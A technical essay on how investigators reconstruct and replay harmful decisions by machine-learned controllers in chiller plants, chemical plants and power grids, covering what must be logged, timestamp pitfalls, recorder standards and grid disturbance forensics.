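# Investigating harmful decisions by machine-learned controllers in physical infrastructure

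## Learned controllers in physical infrastructure and what an investigation must find out

Automatic controllers run power grids, chemical plants, waterworks and large buildings. They read measurements, compare them with the operators' targets, and send commands to valves, pumps, fans and breakers. In most of these systems, an engineer wrote the rule that turns measurements into commands, and an investigator can read that rule after an accident. A machine-learned controller (ML controller) computes its commands wholly or partly with a model learned from data. Its rule consists of numerical parameters that no engineer chose individually, and in some systems those parameters change every day. If an ML controller's command damages equipment or injures someone, reading the rule will explain little, so the investigator has to reconstruct that particular decision from whatever records survive.

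### One control cycle

The policy is the learned function that turns inputs into a proposed action. It is one part of a control loop, and most of the other parts can also change what happens. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes such a loop in unusual detail. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, controlled the chiller plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. A chiller plant makes the cold water that carries heat out of a building. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program learns from recorded or live experience which actions bring the most reward. Here the program was rewarded for low energy use.

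The cycle starts every five minutes, when the building management system, the software that supervises the building's equipment, records sensor readings of temperatures, water flows and which machines are on. (Utilities and pipelines use a similar system called SCADA, supervisory control and data acquisition, through which operators monitor and command distant equipment.) The building's readings then travel over a network and through preprocessing, which in this case reduced them to 50 numbers. Many plants also store measurements in a database called a historian, often in compressed form, so the stored value may differ from the one the policy received.

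The policy then searches for a good action, meaning a set of 12 settings. It samples about 100,000 candidates that respect fixed limits. For each one, several neural networks predict the plant's energy use and 24 other quantities that have to stay within bounds. The networks share a design but start training from different random values, and the spread of their predictions, σ, serves as a measure of uncertainty around the average prediction, μ. The program discards any candidate for which

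$$\mu_c + \alpha\sigma_c > u,$$

where *c* is a bounded quantity, *u* its limit and α a weight on caution. From the rest it normally takes the candidate with the highest value of $-\mu_E - \alpha\sigma_E$, that is, low predicted energy use *E* and little disagreement among the networks. With probability ε it instead draws a candidate at random, with the odds tilted towards low energy use and *high* disagreement, because uncertain actions yield informative data. All this has to finish within a minute.

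The policy's chosen action next goes to a safety layer, fixed logic that checks, limits or replaces it. In these buildings, the management system could modify an action before passing it on. The equipment mostly receives setpoints, which are target values such as a chilled-water temperature of 42°F. A lower-level controller works to hold each target. In industry, this is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that sits next to the machine and runs fixed control logic. The controller drives the actuator, which is the valve, motor or compressor that makes the physical change. The water warms or cools, and five minutes later the sensors report the result as the next input. A bad command therefore also changes the data used to choose later commands.

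### How much authority the model has

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, distinguishes three uses of AI in a plant (Yokogawa, 2022). The model can suggest target values to an operator, who decides whether to enter them. It can enter the target values itself and leave conventional control loops to reach them, which is usually called supervisory control. Or it can set the manipulated variable directly, such as how far a valve opens. After an accident with an advisory system, the investigator needs to know what the operator saw and did. Under supervisory control, a conventional loop stands between the model and the machine, and that loop may be what failed. Under direct control, neither an operator nor a conventional loop stands between them, and the remaining protection is the interlocks, which are fixed to block dangerous operations.

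An investigator can tell from a plant's wiring whether a learned controller's outputs pass through a person before reaching the equipment. The terms used in publications are a poor guide. Luo and colleagues, for example, write of "recommendations", but Trane's modified system accepted them with no person in between.

Policies also differ in whether they keep learning. A frozen policy has the same parameters until someone installs new ones, whereas the team retrained the chiller policy daily on all data up to that day. Over a three-month test, that implies about ninety model versions. Perhaps half of them ever controlled the equipment, since the learned controller and Trane's conventional one mostly ran on alternate days. An investigator who arrives a week late and examines the model then in service is examining a different version from the one that made the decision.

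### Google's data centres

The best-known deployment, in Google's data centres, at first only recommended actions to human operators. Google (2016) announced that machine learning from its DeepMind laboratory had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out by hand, which they found laborious. Gamble and Gao (2018) reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that by August 2018 the system was implementing its own actions in several data centres. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and sent its choice back to the site, where the local control system checked it against its own constraints before acting on it.

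Average savings were then about 30 percent. Google had confined the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, giving up some savings for safety. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, including a filter that removes low-confidence actions, automatic failover to a neutral state, and a human override that takes precedence over the AI. For an investigator, each safeguard is also another possible reason why the command that reached a pump differed from the one the model computed.

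Outsiders disagree about whether this algorithm was reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes it that way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source that rules out predictive control, in which a program forecasts the results of candidate actions and picks the best. Luo and colleagues, several of them from DeepMind and Google, call their own method reinforcement learning and describe its core as similar to the data-centre algorithm, which supports the 2024 review's description. But the 2018 description would fit either method, so an investigator would need the code to tell which was used.

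The system's status in 2026 is also unclear. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it in the present tense, but says it processes sensor data every minute, whereas Google's engineers said every five minutes. The magazine also gives the saving as 40 percent, while Google wrote "up to" 40 percent. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), Google's own paper on AI and the environment, discusses data-centre efficiency and cooling without mentioning AI control. That omission is weak evidence, and Google may well still run the system.

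### A distillation column in Japan

In Yokogawa's case, the learned controller had more direct authority over a more hazardous process. At a chemical plant then owned by JSR, a distillation column separated two substances with similar boiling points, using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could quickly disrupt the process. Conventional feedback loops had not controlled the column adequately, so experienced operators set the valves by hand. A reinforcement-learning policy set them instead for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

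According to Yokogawa, the companies moved to the live plant in stages. They built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the policy in it. They then compared the policy's behaviour with past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and later with live data, asking veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. They connected it to the valves only after these checks, with the existing interlocks in place and a plan for AI malfunctions.

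The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and in March 2023 Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the controller. By the companies' own figures, the controller used 40 percent less steam than manual operation, and they report no problems over nearly a year. Engineers had modified the plant during the shutdown, and the same model stayed in use afterwards. Yokogawa presents this as a sign of robustness, and it probably is, but it also means that a frozen policy was running a plant that had changed since the policy was trained. An investigator would therefore have to check the state of the plant as carefully as the version of the model.

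The technology has since become an ordinary product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces that AI functions come as standard in version R7.02 of CENTUM, the company's main plant control system, which goes on sale on 19 November 2026. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote and no person reviewed before publication, the learned policy runs as a block inside the field controller, the same device that executes the conventional loops, and operators watch it from their usual screens. The summary also describes a companion function that estimates product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. If a plant feeds that estimate to a learned controller, the investigator has to reconstruct both models.

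According to the same account, Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. That figure covers the whole product line and does not indicate how many plants will turn on the new function.

### How far the practice extends

Beyond these two cases, most public evidence of learned controllers in closed loops concerns cooling. The 2024 review of safe reinforcement learning also cites telecommunications sites run by the Canadian company TELUS and a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in Northern Europe, where learning agents began controlling the heating and cooling in 2020. The 2026 economics survey describes the evidence from the two Trane buildings, with savings of 9 and 13 percent, as a pair of field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) reports growing use of AI in data-centre cooling but warns that the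 advertised savings are hard to compare.

Grid operators describe more modest uses of machine learning. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the operator of most of the Texas grid, presents it as a way to improve forecasts and give recommendations to control-room staff. PJM (2024), which runs the grid for 67 million people in the United States, calls its work exploration and experimentation. A working group of CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, studied AI in network operation from 2022 to 2024, and its concerns included the cognitive load on human operators. The newest products for power and water plants are also designed to assist operators. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) reports the manufacturer's claim that its agents help staff resolve issues faster.

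*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with other American agencies and counterparts in six countries, gives a broader picture. It sorts uses of AI by the Purdue model, a standard scheme that numbers the layers of an industrial network from field devices (level 0) to business systems (levels 4 and 5).

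| Level | Typical equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of training data |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads, holding a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA and operator screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Historians, site-wide supervision | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
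| 4–5 | Business networks | Workflow and data analysis, including language models |

Only level 1 comes close to closing a control loop, and nothing there is as ambitious as a policy that sets the valves of a distillation column. The table mixes established uses with potential ones, so it is not a count of deployed systems. Still, it is consistent with the grid operators' own papers in showing that, in grids and most process plants, machine learning is mainly used to forecast, warn and advise, while a person or a conventional controller acts. Companies don't have to announce what they install, so actual practice may have gone further.

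Advisory systems can contribute to accidents too. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI may overlook safety-critical information that the AI misses. An investigator would then need a record of both the system's advice and the operator's action.

### Four questions

To illustrate what an investigation has to establish, suppose the chiller plant serving the clinic's complex runs one chiller on an afternoon when it needed two, and the clinic overheats.

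An investigator needs timestamped records of the action the policy proposed, the action that remained after the safety checks, and what the equipment did. If a plant ran only one chiller, for example, the policy may have proposed two and the safety layer may have blocked the second, or the second chiller may have failed to start. It may also have been one of the days when the conventional controller was running the plant. The software that translated the policy's output into equipment commands can change too, as it did several times during the experiments by Luo and colleagues.

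An investigation must next establish what inputs the controller received. The policy worked from sensor readings, which can differ from true conditions in the building because sensors drift. The chiller team found temperature sensors that had drifted out of calibration and then jumped when technicians reset them. The policy had learned to compensate for some of the error, so a value in the data historian that someone later corrected could mislead an investigator who took it for the policy's input. The inputs also included limits set by operators. The policy had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions, some of which depended on values the facility manager chose, and certain combinations left it no permissible action.

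Investigators can test the record directly by replay, which means running the recorded model version on the recorded inputs and checking whether it produces the recorded action. Replaying the chiller policy requires its random draws as well as the 50 input numbers, because the policy sampled its candidate actions and sometimes explored at random. Without those draws, a failed replay might mean that the record is false or only that the draws were different. Engineers also could not count on recreating a lost version by retraining on the same data, because each network began from random values and received the data in its own order. The building's owner will want to know whether the version now in service would repeat the mistake. Testing that requires running the current model on the old inputs, and a reassuring result would not explain the accident.

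The last and hardest question is why the controller chose one chiller. One chiller drew less power than two at a cooling load of about 200 tons (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts of cooling) but more at 800, so a false low reading of the load could have made one chiller appear more economical. Counterfactual replay can test this by changing only the load reading and running the policy again. If the policy now calls for two chillers, the false reading changed its decision. If it still calls for one, the fault may lie in the constraints or the model. A model can be at fault even if it predicts well. Luo and colleagues found that models trained on the old controller's data often ignored the proposed action and predicted well from the state of the plant alone, because the old controller had hardly varied its actions.

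Even a successful counterfactual replay shows only what the controller would have decided. Whether a second chiller would have kept the clinic cool depends on pipes, pumps and weather, so an investigator needs a model of the plant to find out. Yokogawa had a simulator because it had trained its policy in one. The chiller team had no high-fidelity simulator, so an investigator there would have to build one or rely on engineering estimates.

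## What must be recorded for a controller's decision to be replayed

A decision can be replayed only if the plant's records include everything that shaped the controller's command. Writing the command as a function gives a list of these things.

### The command as a function

In one control cycle, at time *t*, the software makes three computations:

$$z_t = g_\phi(x_t, h_t), \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(z_t, h_t, \omega_t), \qquad a_t = s_\lambda(p_t, x_t, h_t).$$

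Preprocessing *g*, with settings φ such as scaling factors, turns the raw inputs *x* into the numbers *z* that the policy receives. The policy π, with learned parameters θ, computes a proposed action *p*. The safety layer *s*, with limits λ, turns the proposal into the command *a*. The internal memory *h* is anything the software carries over from earlier cycles, such as the last valid reading or a running average, and ω stands for random draws. All of this runs on a particular runtime *r*, the combination of processor, software libraries and number format.

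| Term | What to keep | Without it, nobody can tell whether… |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs *x* | Values exactly as they reached the controller, with error flags | the controller mishandled good readings or acted reasonably on bad ones |
| Preprocessing *g*, φ | Code version, scaling factors, rules for missing values | a wrong number came from the sensor or from the software behind it |
| Parameters θ | The model file itself | this model version gave the command or another one did |
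| Internal memory *h* | A snapshot, or every input since the last restart | an earlier event tipped the choice |
| Random draws ω | The seed and the code of the random-number generator | a failed replay means a false record or only different draws |
| Runtime *r* | Processor type, library versions, number format | a small mismatch comes from rounding or from a different model |
| Safety layer *s*, λ | Limits in force, code version, and both *p* and *a* | the policy proposed the harmful action or the safety layer produced it |

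An investigator can work around some gaps in the record. If the snapshot of internal memory is missing but the input log is complete, the investigator can rebuild the memory by running the controller forward from its last restart. If the random draws are missing, the investigator can run the policy thousands of times with new ones and estimate how often it gives the recorded action, but a seed would have shown whether the policy gave that action or not. Missing parameters are much harder to work around, because retraining usually produces a different model. An investigator also can't work out what the policy proposed from a command that the safety layer has capped. If the cap on a battery's output is 2 megawatts and the command was 2, the policy may have proposed 2 or 20.

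Recording the seed, the number from which a generator computes all its "random" draws, also saves space. Storing every candidate action that the chiller policy sampled would take about 1.4 GB a day at four bytes per setting, while a seed takes a few bytes per cycle. The seed reproduces the draws only if the same generator code is called in the same order.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, give a similar list from digital forensics. They write that replay may depend on the model version, preprocessing, inference settings and random seed, and also on changes that a model's provider makes without notice. Such changes are a concern for any plant whose policy runs in a vendor's cloud. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model and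 configuration that produced it. A version name in a log is weaker evidence, since someone can install a different file under the same name. A controller could instead log a cryptographic hash of the model file with each decision. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The operator still has to keep the file, because the hash only identifies it.

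### When a value was measured, received and used

The record also needs three times for each input: when the sensor measured it, when it arrived, and when the policy used it. Industrial systems commonly record the first two. OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging data between industrial devices, attaches a source timestamp and a server timestamp to a value. According to the OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue*, the device that supplies the value applies the source timestamp, and the server timestamp records when the server received the value or "knew it to be accurate". The controller has to log when it used the value, because DataValue has no field for that time and a data server can't detect it.

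The server timestamp can make a reading from a failed sensor look current. In an example from the same specification, a device checks a value every half second and reports only changes. Three minutes after the last report, the server still gives the old value a new timestamp, because no report is supposed to mean no change. If the device's measuring circuit has hung while its network connection stays up, the reading is three minutes old but looks half a second old. The source timestamp would show the reading's age, but it should give the time of the last change, so a steady reading from a working sensor would have an equally old one. An investigator therefore needs both timestamps and some idea of how much the quantity normally fluctuates. A three-minute-old source timestamp on a grid voltage reading would be suspicious, for example, because grid voltage rarely stays constant that long.

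Even fresh values can reach a policy in a different order from one run to the next. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot in which one program detects objects in camera images and another, the planner, computes a command every 20 milliseconds from the latest detections. In one run, the planner computes its command at 40 milliseconds from image 3. In another, the detector takes slightly longer and the planner uses image 2, although the code and the images are the same. If the command based on image 2 causes a fault, engineers may have to repeat the test many times before the fault reappears. With a log of which image the planner used, they could see immediately that the command came from image 2.

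The alternative is to remove the variation. Huang and colleagues make every component read its inputs and deliver its outputs at fixed instants, regardless of when the computation runs, a principle already used in automotive software. They prove that if each function always gives the same output for the same input, the robot's behaviour depends only on its structure, timing settings, initial state and functions, and not on how the processor schedules the work. Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026), in *RSLCPP*, also got identical results from the same robot software on different processors. Both teams worked in simulation, where a slow computation can delay the simulated clock. A live controller has to meet its deadlines in real time, and if it misses one, only a log will show which values it used.

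### An invented example: the grid battery

In a hypothetical case, a 2-megawatt battery is connected to a feeder, a line that distributes electricity to a district. Every second, a learned policy sets the battery's output from 500 inputs, including voltages, prices and the battery's state of charge.

At 16:03:10, a meter reports that the voltage at the battery is 96 percent of its nominal value. Then the meter stops sending. The data server flags the reading as bad and supplies no value. The preprocessing software fills the gap with the last good reading, so the policy keeps receiving 96 percent. Meanwhile, a factory shuts down for the day, and with less load on the feeder the true voltage climbs to 106 percent. At 16:07:00 the price of electricity jumps. Because the price is high and the voltage appears low, the policy orders full discharge. Each megawatt fed in raises the local voltage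 by 2.5 percentage points, so the voltage reaches 111 percent. Protective relays, which act at 110 percent, disconnect the battery and several nearby solar installations.

The next morning, a technician in good faith fills the gap in the historian with readings from a neighbouring meter. This helps anyone who uses the data for billing or planning, but the historian now holds 106 percent for 16:07:00. An investigator who feeds that value to the correct model version finds that the policy keeps the battery idle, so the recorded command looks inexplicable. The investigator might reasonably but mistakenly suspect a wrong model version, a forged command log, a random exploratory action or a software bug.

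Historians can keep track of such corrections. The OPC Foundation's *4 Concepts*, part of the specification for historical data, gives failed sensors, failed communication and poor calibration as reasons for changing a stored value. It allows a historian to keep the original value, record who changed it, and create an audit record of the edit. A reply to a user in the OPC Foundation's *opc ua historical access read raw and modified values* says that a historian need not keep the old values, although most can, and that an ordinary query leaves them out, so investigators have to request them specifically.

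In the battery case, even that request might turn up nothing. The OPC specification does not require a historian to create a modification record when someone first inserts data from an offline source, and the technician did not overwrite an earlier value. The 106 percent could therefore look like an original reading. An unedited historian would not have solved the problem either, because it would have shown a gap where the policy received 96 percent.

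The controller's own record would have made the decision reproducible. It would have shown a missing raw value with an error flag, a preprocessed value of 96 percent, a measurement time of 16:03:10 and a time of use of 16:07:00, which means the reading was 230 seconds old. Replaying the decision with 96 percent gives full discharge, which matches the command. Recording both the raw and preprocessed values also helps to locate the fault. If the raw value had been 96 percent with a good status, the investigator would look at the meter. A missing raw value suggests a fault in the link or a dead meter, and the investigator would also look at who decided that the software could repeat an old voltage indefinitely.

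### Exact, approximate and counterfactual replay

Exact replay means that the recorded model and inputs reproduce the recorded action to the last bit. It can fail even when every record is true, because processors and libraries round numbers differently. Replay within a tolerance accepts any result $\hat a_t$ for which

$$|\hat a_t - a_t| \le \varepsilon.$$

The tolerance ε should depend on how large a difference matters to the equipment. A difference of 0.2 kilowatts in a 2,000-kilowatt discharge has no effect on the feeder, so a tolerance of one kilowatt would be reasonable. The investigator should set the tolerance before running the replay, because otherwise they may widen it until the result fits. A tolerance doesn't work when the policy chooses between distinct options, such as running one chiller or two, because a tiny rounding difference can reverse a close choice. In that case it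 makes more sense to compare the policy's scores for the options and see whether they were nearly tied.

A replay can also reproduce the recorded command with the wrong model version. In the battery example, the safety layer caps commands at 2 megawatts, so every version that proposes at least that much produces the same command. If the operator retrains the policy daily, yesterday's version might pass the test too. An investigator can guard against this by comparing the uncapped proposals and by replaying ordinary operation from before the accident. An hour of operation contains 3,600 decisions, and a wrong version is unlikely to match them all.

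Software for recording AI agents (programs in which a language model calls software tools) makes similar distinctions. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder with five replay modes. The "exact" mode runs nothing and only checks whether the record contains a fixed software environment and a seed for every model call. *NovaFabric* does not guarantee identical replay of models hosted elsewhere, because their providers change them. In "mocked" replay, the agent's program runs again and receives the recorded answers from models and tools. By default, the replay stops if the program makes a call that has no recorded answer.

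Counterfactual replay of a physical controller runs into the same obstacle. An investigator can replace 96 percent with 106 at 16:07:00 and run the policy once, with no knowledge of the feeder. The policy now keeps the battery idle. But the recorded inputs for 16:07:01 come from a feeder that was receiving 2 megawatts, and in the changed history it received none. The next inputs depend on the current state of the plant *y*, the action and outside influences *w*, such as the weather and other customers' demand:

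$$y_{t+1} = f(y_t, a_t, w_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = m(y_{t+1}),$$

where *m* stands for measurement by the sensors. As soon as the action differs from the recorded one, the investigator has to calculate the following inputs with a model of the plant, *f*. If the change leaves the action as it was, the recorded inputs remain valid and the replay can continue without one.

In the invented case, the plant model is the single equation *V* = 106 + 2.5*P*, where *V* is the voltage in percent and *P* is the battery's output in megawatts. An idle battery leaves the voltage at 106, half power raises it to 108.5, and only an output above 1.6 megawatts trips the relays. So the accident would not have happened with a correct reading, or with a safety layer that capped the output at 1.5 megawatts. On a real feeder, the outcome would also depend on the resistance of the line and on how other equipment reacted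 to the voltage, so the reliability of the conclusion would depend on how accurately the investigator modeled them.

Recorded data cannot replace that model. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes replaying production data to compare how different models or prompts would have behaved, without access to the live system. This should work up to the first action that differs. After that, the comparison needs answers to requests that the original agent never made, and the recorded data does not contain them.

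### Policies that keep learning

If a policy learns during operation, each update computes new parameters:

$$(\theta_{k+1}, q_{k+1}) = U(\theta_k, q_k, D_k, \omega_k).$$

Here *D* is the data used in update *k*, ω now stands for the random draws in training, and *q* is the training algorithm's memory, such as its running averages of past corrections. When updates are rare, the operator can store a complete copy of every version. Even the chiller team's ninety or so versions would be easy to store if the networks were of moderate size.

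If the battery policy had a million four-byte parameters and learned every second, saving them after every update would take about 346 GB a day. Saving a checkpoint, a full copy of θ and *q*, once an hour would take only 96 MB a day for the parameters, plus the space for *q*. To recover the version in force at 16:07:00, the investigator would load the 16:00 checkpoint and repeat 420 updates. The update log must record the data and their order, the random draws, the learning settings and the moment each new version took control. Most of the data are already in the input record, so the log can refer to them instead of copying them.

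Small rounding differences may grow over hundreds of updates and make a reconstruction diverge from the original. Recording a 32-byte hash of the parameters after each update would take under 3 MB of storage a day and show exactly where the divergence began, but it could not correct it. An operator who needs a guaranteed copy of the parameters should save checkpoints more often, or have the controller learn in batches and keep each resulting version.

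### How much storage this takes

The battery's inputs are cheap to keep. Five hundred four-byte values a second make 2,000 bytes, which comes to

$$500 \times 4 \times 86{,}400 = 172{,}800{,}000 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 173 MB a day and 63 GB a year. Adding an eight-byte measurement time and an eight-byte arrival time for every value, plus one time of use per cycle, raises the total to about 316 GB a year before compression. That still fits on one ordinary disk. The chiller policy's 50 inputs every five minutes would need only 21 MB a year without timestamps.

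Camera images need far more storage. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) includes example records with a camera frame of 307,200 bytes, about 154 times as much as one second of the battery's inputs. Storing one such frame every ten seconds takes 2.7 GB a day, while storing 30 frames a second takes about 796 GB a day, or 291 TB a year. An operator might then keep only the minutes around an incident or compress the images, but a policy that saw the uncompressed images may respond differently to compressed ones. Most grid and process equipment has numeric inputs, however, so storage cost is a poor reason to discard them.

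### The ethical black box and IEEE 7001

The idea of a standard recorder for such data comes mainly from robotics. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in 2017 that robots should carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which they called an ethical black box. The 2022 draft standard by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues defines a data format for these recorders in social robots, which are designed to interact with people. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the project had built and tested recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO.

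The draft has two features that would suit an industrial controller. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot disturb control. The format also has separate fields for each actuator's commanded position and the position it reached, which helps to distinguish a bad command from a motor that failed to execute its command.

However, the format requires little of the information needed for replay. The only mandatory contents of an operating record are housekeeping items such as its size, the time on the recorder's clock and on the robot's, and a checksum. Sensor readings, actuator positions, decisions and the robot's version number are all optional. The format has no field for model parameters or random seeds, although a manufacturer could put them in fields reserved for its own use. By default, the recorder saves movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds,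 so it would miss every other decision of the battery policy. The checksum detects accidental damage but isn't cryptographic, so anyone who altered a record could compute a new one.

The recorder also overwrites its oldest data when full. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) compares this with aircraft recorders, which typically hold 17 to 25 hours, and car recorders, some of which hold as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds would be too short in the battery case, where the meter stopped 230 seconds before the harmful command. Twenty-five hours of the battery's inputs would take only 180 MB.

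Winfield and others have tried the approach in staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot, and other volunteers investigated it by interviewing witnesses and studying the recorder's data. Rehearsals like this are a sensible way to find out whether people can combine a log with testimony, but replaying a decision requires more from the log.

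IEEE 7001, which the engineering association IEEE lists as an active standard, sets measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems (IEEE, 2021). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), written by members of the standard's working group, describes the draft. For accident investigators, level 1 requires a device that records the situation around a robot. Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs. Level 3 requires the log to follow an existing standard and include high-level decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log.

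A learned controller could apparently reach level 5 in this scheme even if nobody kept the model file. The scheme doesn't require seeds or internal memory to be recorded either, and "sensor inputs" could mean the battery's missing raw voltage or the 96 percent that replaced it. Winfield, Booth and colleagues write that the draft specifies the recorder's functions only "at a very generic level". They also note that an explanation generated by the system could introduce errors, which is a particular problem at level 4. A neural network that computes an output from 500 numbers has no stated reason to log, and for replay those numbers are more useful than an explanation that another program produced afterwards.

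### Records for AI agents and the proposals of 2026

The proposal closest to the replay formula concerns language-model agents. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide the necessary information into activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools an agent used. They recommend that incident reports give the exact model and system version, and runtime details such as random seeds where these are not sensitive. They also recommend that developers keep change logs for each version and be prepared, in severe cases, to give investigators access to the same version in the same runtime environment.

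They also recommend storing the inputs and outputs of every component, including the ordinary code around the model. For the battery, that code includes the preprocessing, so the log would have contained the decisive evidence, which is the missing voltage and its replacement. The operator would still have had to keep the log long enough. They suggest a default storage period that operators extend after an incident or where the stakes are high, and cite Anthropic's practice at the time of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Thirty days would be enough for a tripped feeder but might be too short for slow damage to a turbine or transformer, which can take months to show.

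Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out causes specific to particular fields. As a result, it calls for timestamps but does not separate the time a value was measured from the time it was used, which matters more for a battery controller than for a chatbot. They illustrate the framework with a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, for which they had only public information, so the case shows what investigators would need but not that the full record would be enough.

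The newest proposals mostly extend this work on agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions after the fact. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for "utility-grade audit trails" for agents in power systems. Both are goals, and an engineer would still have to work out which fields to store. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that the input an agent acted on may no longer exist after an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun address that concern with an order for collecting evidence, from processor memory, which may vanish within a single request, to training data, which lasts longest. For a controller, this order suggests that staff should copy its internal memory before restarting it, even though restarting is a natural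 first reaction to a fault. The two researchers describe their procedure as a preliminary framework that nobody has yet evaluated on a body of real investigations.

The most useful of the 2026 lists for physical equipment comes from robot research. *ETA* (2026) sets out the minimum evidence to keep for each batch of real-robot trials. The list includes controller and firmware versions, calibration dates and errors, the source of each timestamp, and the maximum staleness of the data (how old an input may be when the robot uses it). A staleness limit of even one minute would have exposed the battery's frozen voltage three minutes before the discharge. The list was written for experiments, in which someone prepares the record in advance, but none of these items is specific to a laboratory.

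*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a more complete format, in which a single record for each decision covers the model, the fixed rules around it, connected systems and any human override. Investigators would then not have to match separate logs from the policy and the safety layer. Solozobov compared more than 25 existing formats and found none that covered all four areas, but Solozobov also chose the criteria for the comparison. The evaluation relies on published benchmarks rather than a deployment.

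To save space and time, the format keeps full evidence only for high-stakes decisions, samples some others and stores little more than timestamps for the rest. That may be sensible for a system that makes thousands of decisions a second. In the battery case, though, it would probably capture the full discharge at 16:07:00 but miss the moment at 16:03:10 when the voltage reading froze, because the controller was doing nothing unusual then. Recording every cycle takes only 173 MB a day, so the operator can keep them all.

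## Grid disturbance investigations and the recorders they rely on

After a blackout, investigators can often establish when a breaker opened to within a few thousandths of a second, because power companies install recorders that measure what happens on the wires. As far as investigators have reported, the major disturbances to date involved conventional software rather than learned controllers. In several of them, though, a control program disconnected equipment for reasons that the recordings did not show.

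### What the recorders measure

Grid companies use three types of recorder. A sequence-of-events recorder keeps a time-stamped list of discrete changes, such as a breaker opening or an alarm starting. A fault recorder samples voltages and currents at high speed for a second or two when triggered by an event such as a sudden drop in voltage. At 64 samples per cycle on a 60-hertz grid, it samples each quantity 3,840 times a second, enough to show the waveform and which of the three phases failed. A dynamic disturbance recorder runs continuously but stores only calculated values, such as voltage magnitude, frequency and power flow, perhaps 60 times a second. It records slow swings between distant parts of a grid, which can last for minutes without triggering a fault recorder.

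Control rooms also have SCADA data, which cover far more equipment but usually arrive only every few seconds, so a fault that lasts a tenth of a second can fall between two readings. Their timestamps may show when a value arrived rather than when a sensor measured it. SCADA data are still the best record of what the operators saw.

### From recordings to causes

Recorders overwrite old data, so investigators first have to make sure that every company involved saves its records. In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the grid's reliability standards, often does this. According to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-028-1* (2024), requests to hold data usually go out on the day of a major event or the next day, but working out which plants have relevant records takes longer.

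The next job is to align the clocks. A voltage dip reaches recorders several hundred kilometres apart within a few milliseconds. If one recorder puts the dip at 12:00:05.0 and another puts it at 12:00:06.8, one clock is wrong by about 1.8 seconds. If the first clock follows satellite time, the investigators subtract 1.8 seconds from every entry in the second recorder's log. Some error always remains. If clock *A* may be wrong by up to $e_A$ and clock *B* by up to $e_B$, the order of two events is certain only when

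$$|t_A - t_B| > e_A + e_B.$$

Investigators can tell which of two events 5 milliseconds apart came first if both recorders' clocks are accurate to 1 millisecond. If one clock is accurate only to 100 milliseconds, they can't rule out that the supposed effect came before its cause.

Once the timestamps agree, investigators merge the logs into a single sequence of events and look for gaps. For example, a sudden fall in frequency means the grid has lost generation. If the fall is too large for the generators known to have tripped (disconnected automatically), another one must be missing from the sequence.

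Engineers then simulate the event by setting up a model of the grid as it stood a few minutes earlier, with each generator's output and each line's status, and applying the events in order. This model has the same role as the plant model *f* in counterfactual replay, but it covers a country or a continent. Its voltages and frequencies must match the recordings before anyone draws conclusions from it. If they don't, the simulation may have left out a generator trip that nobody noticed, or a controller may have behaved differently from its documentation.

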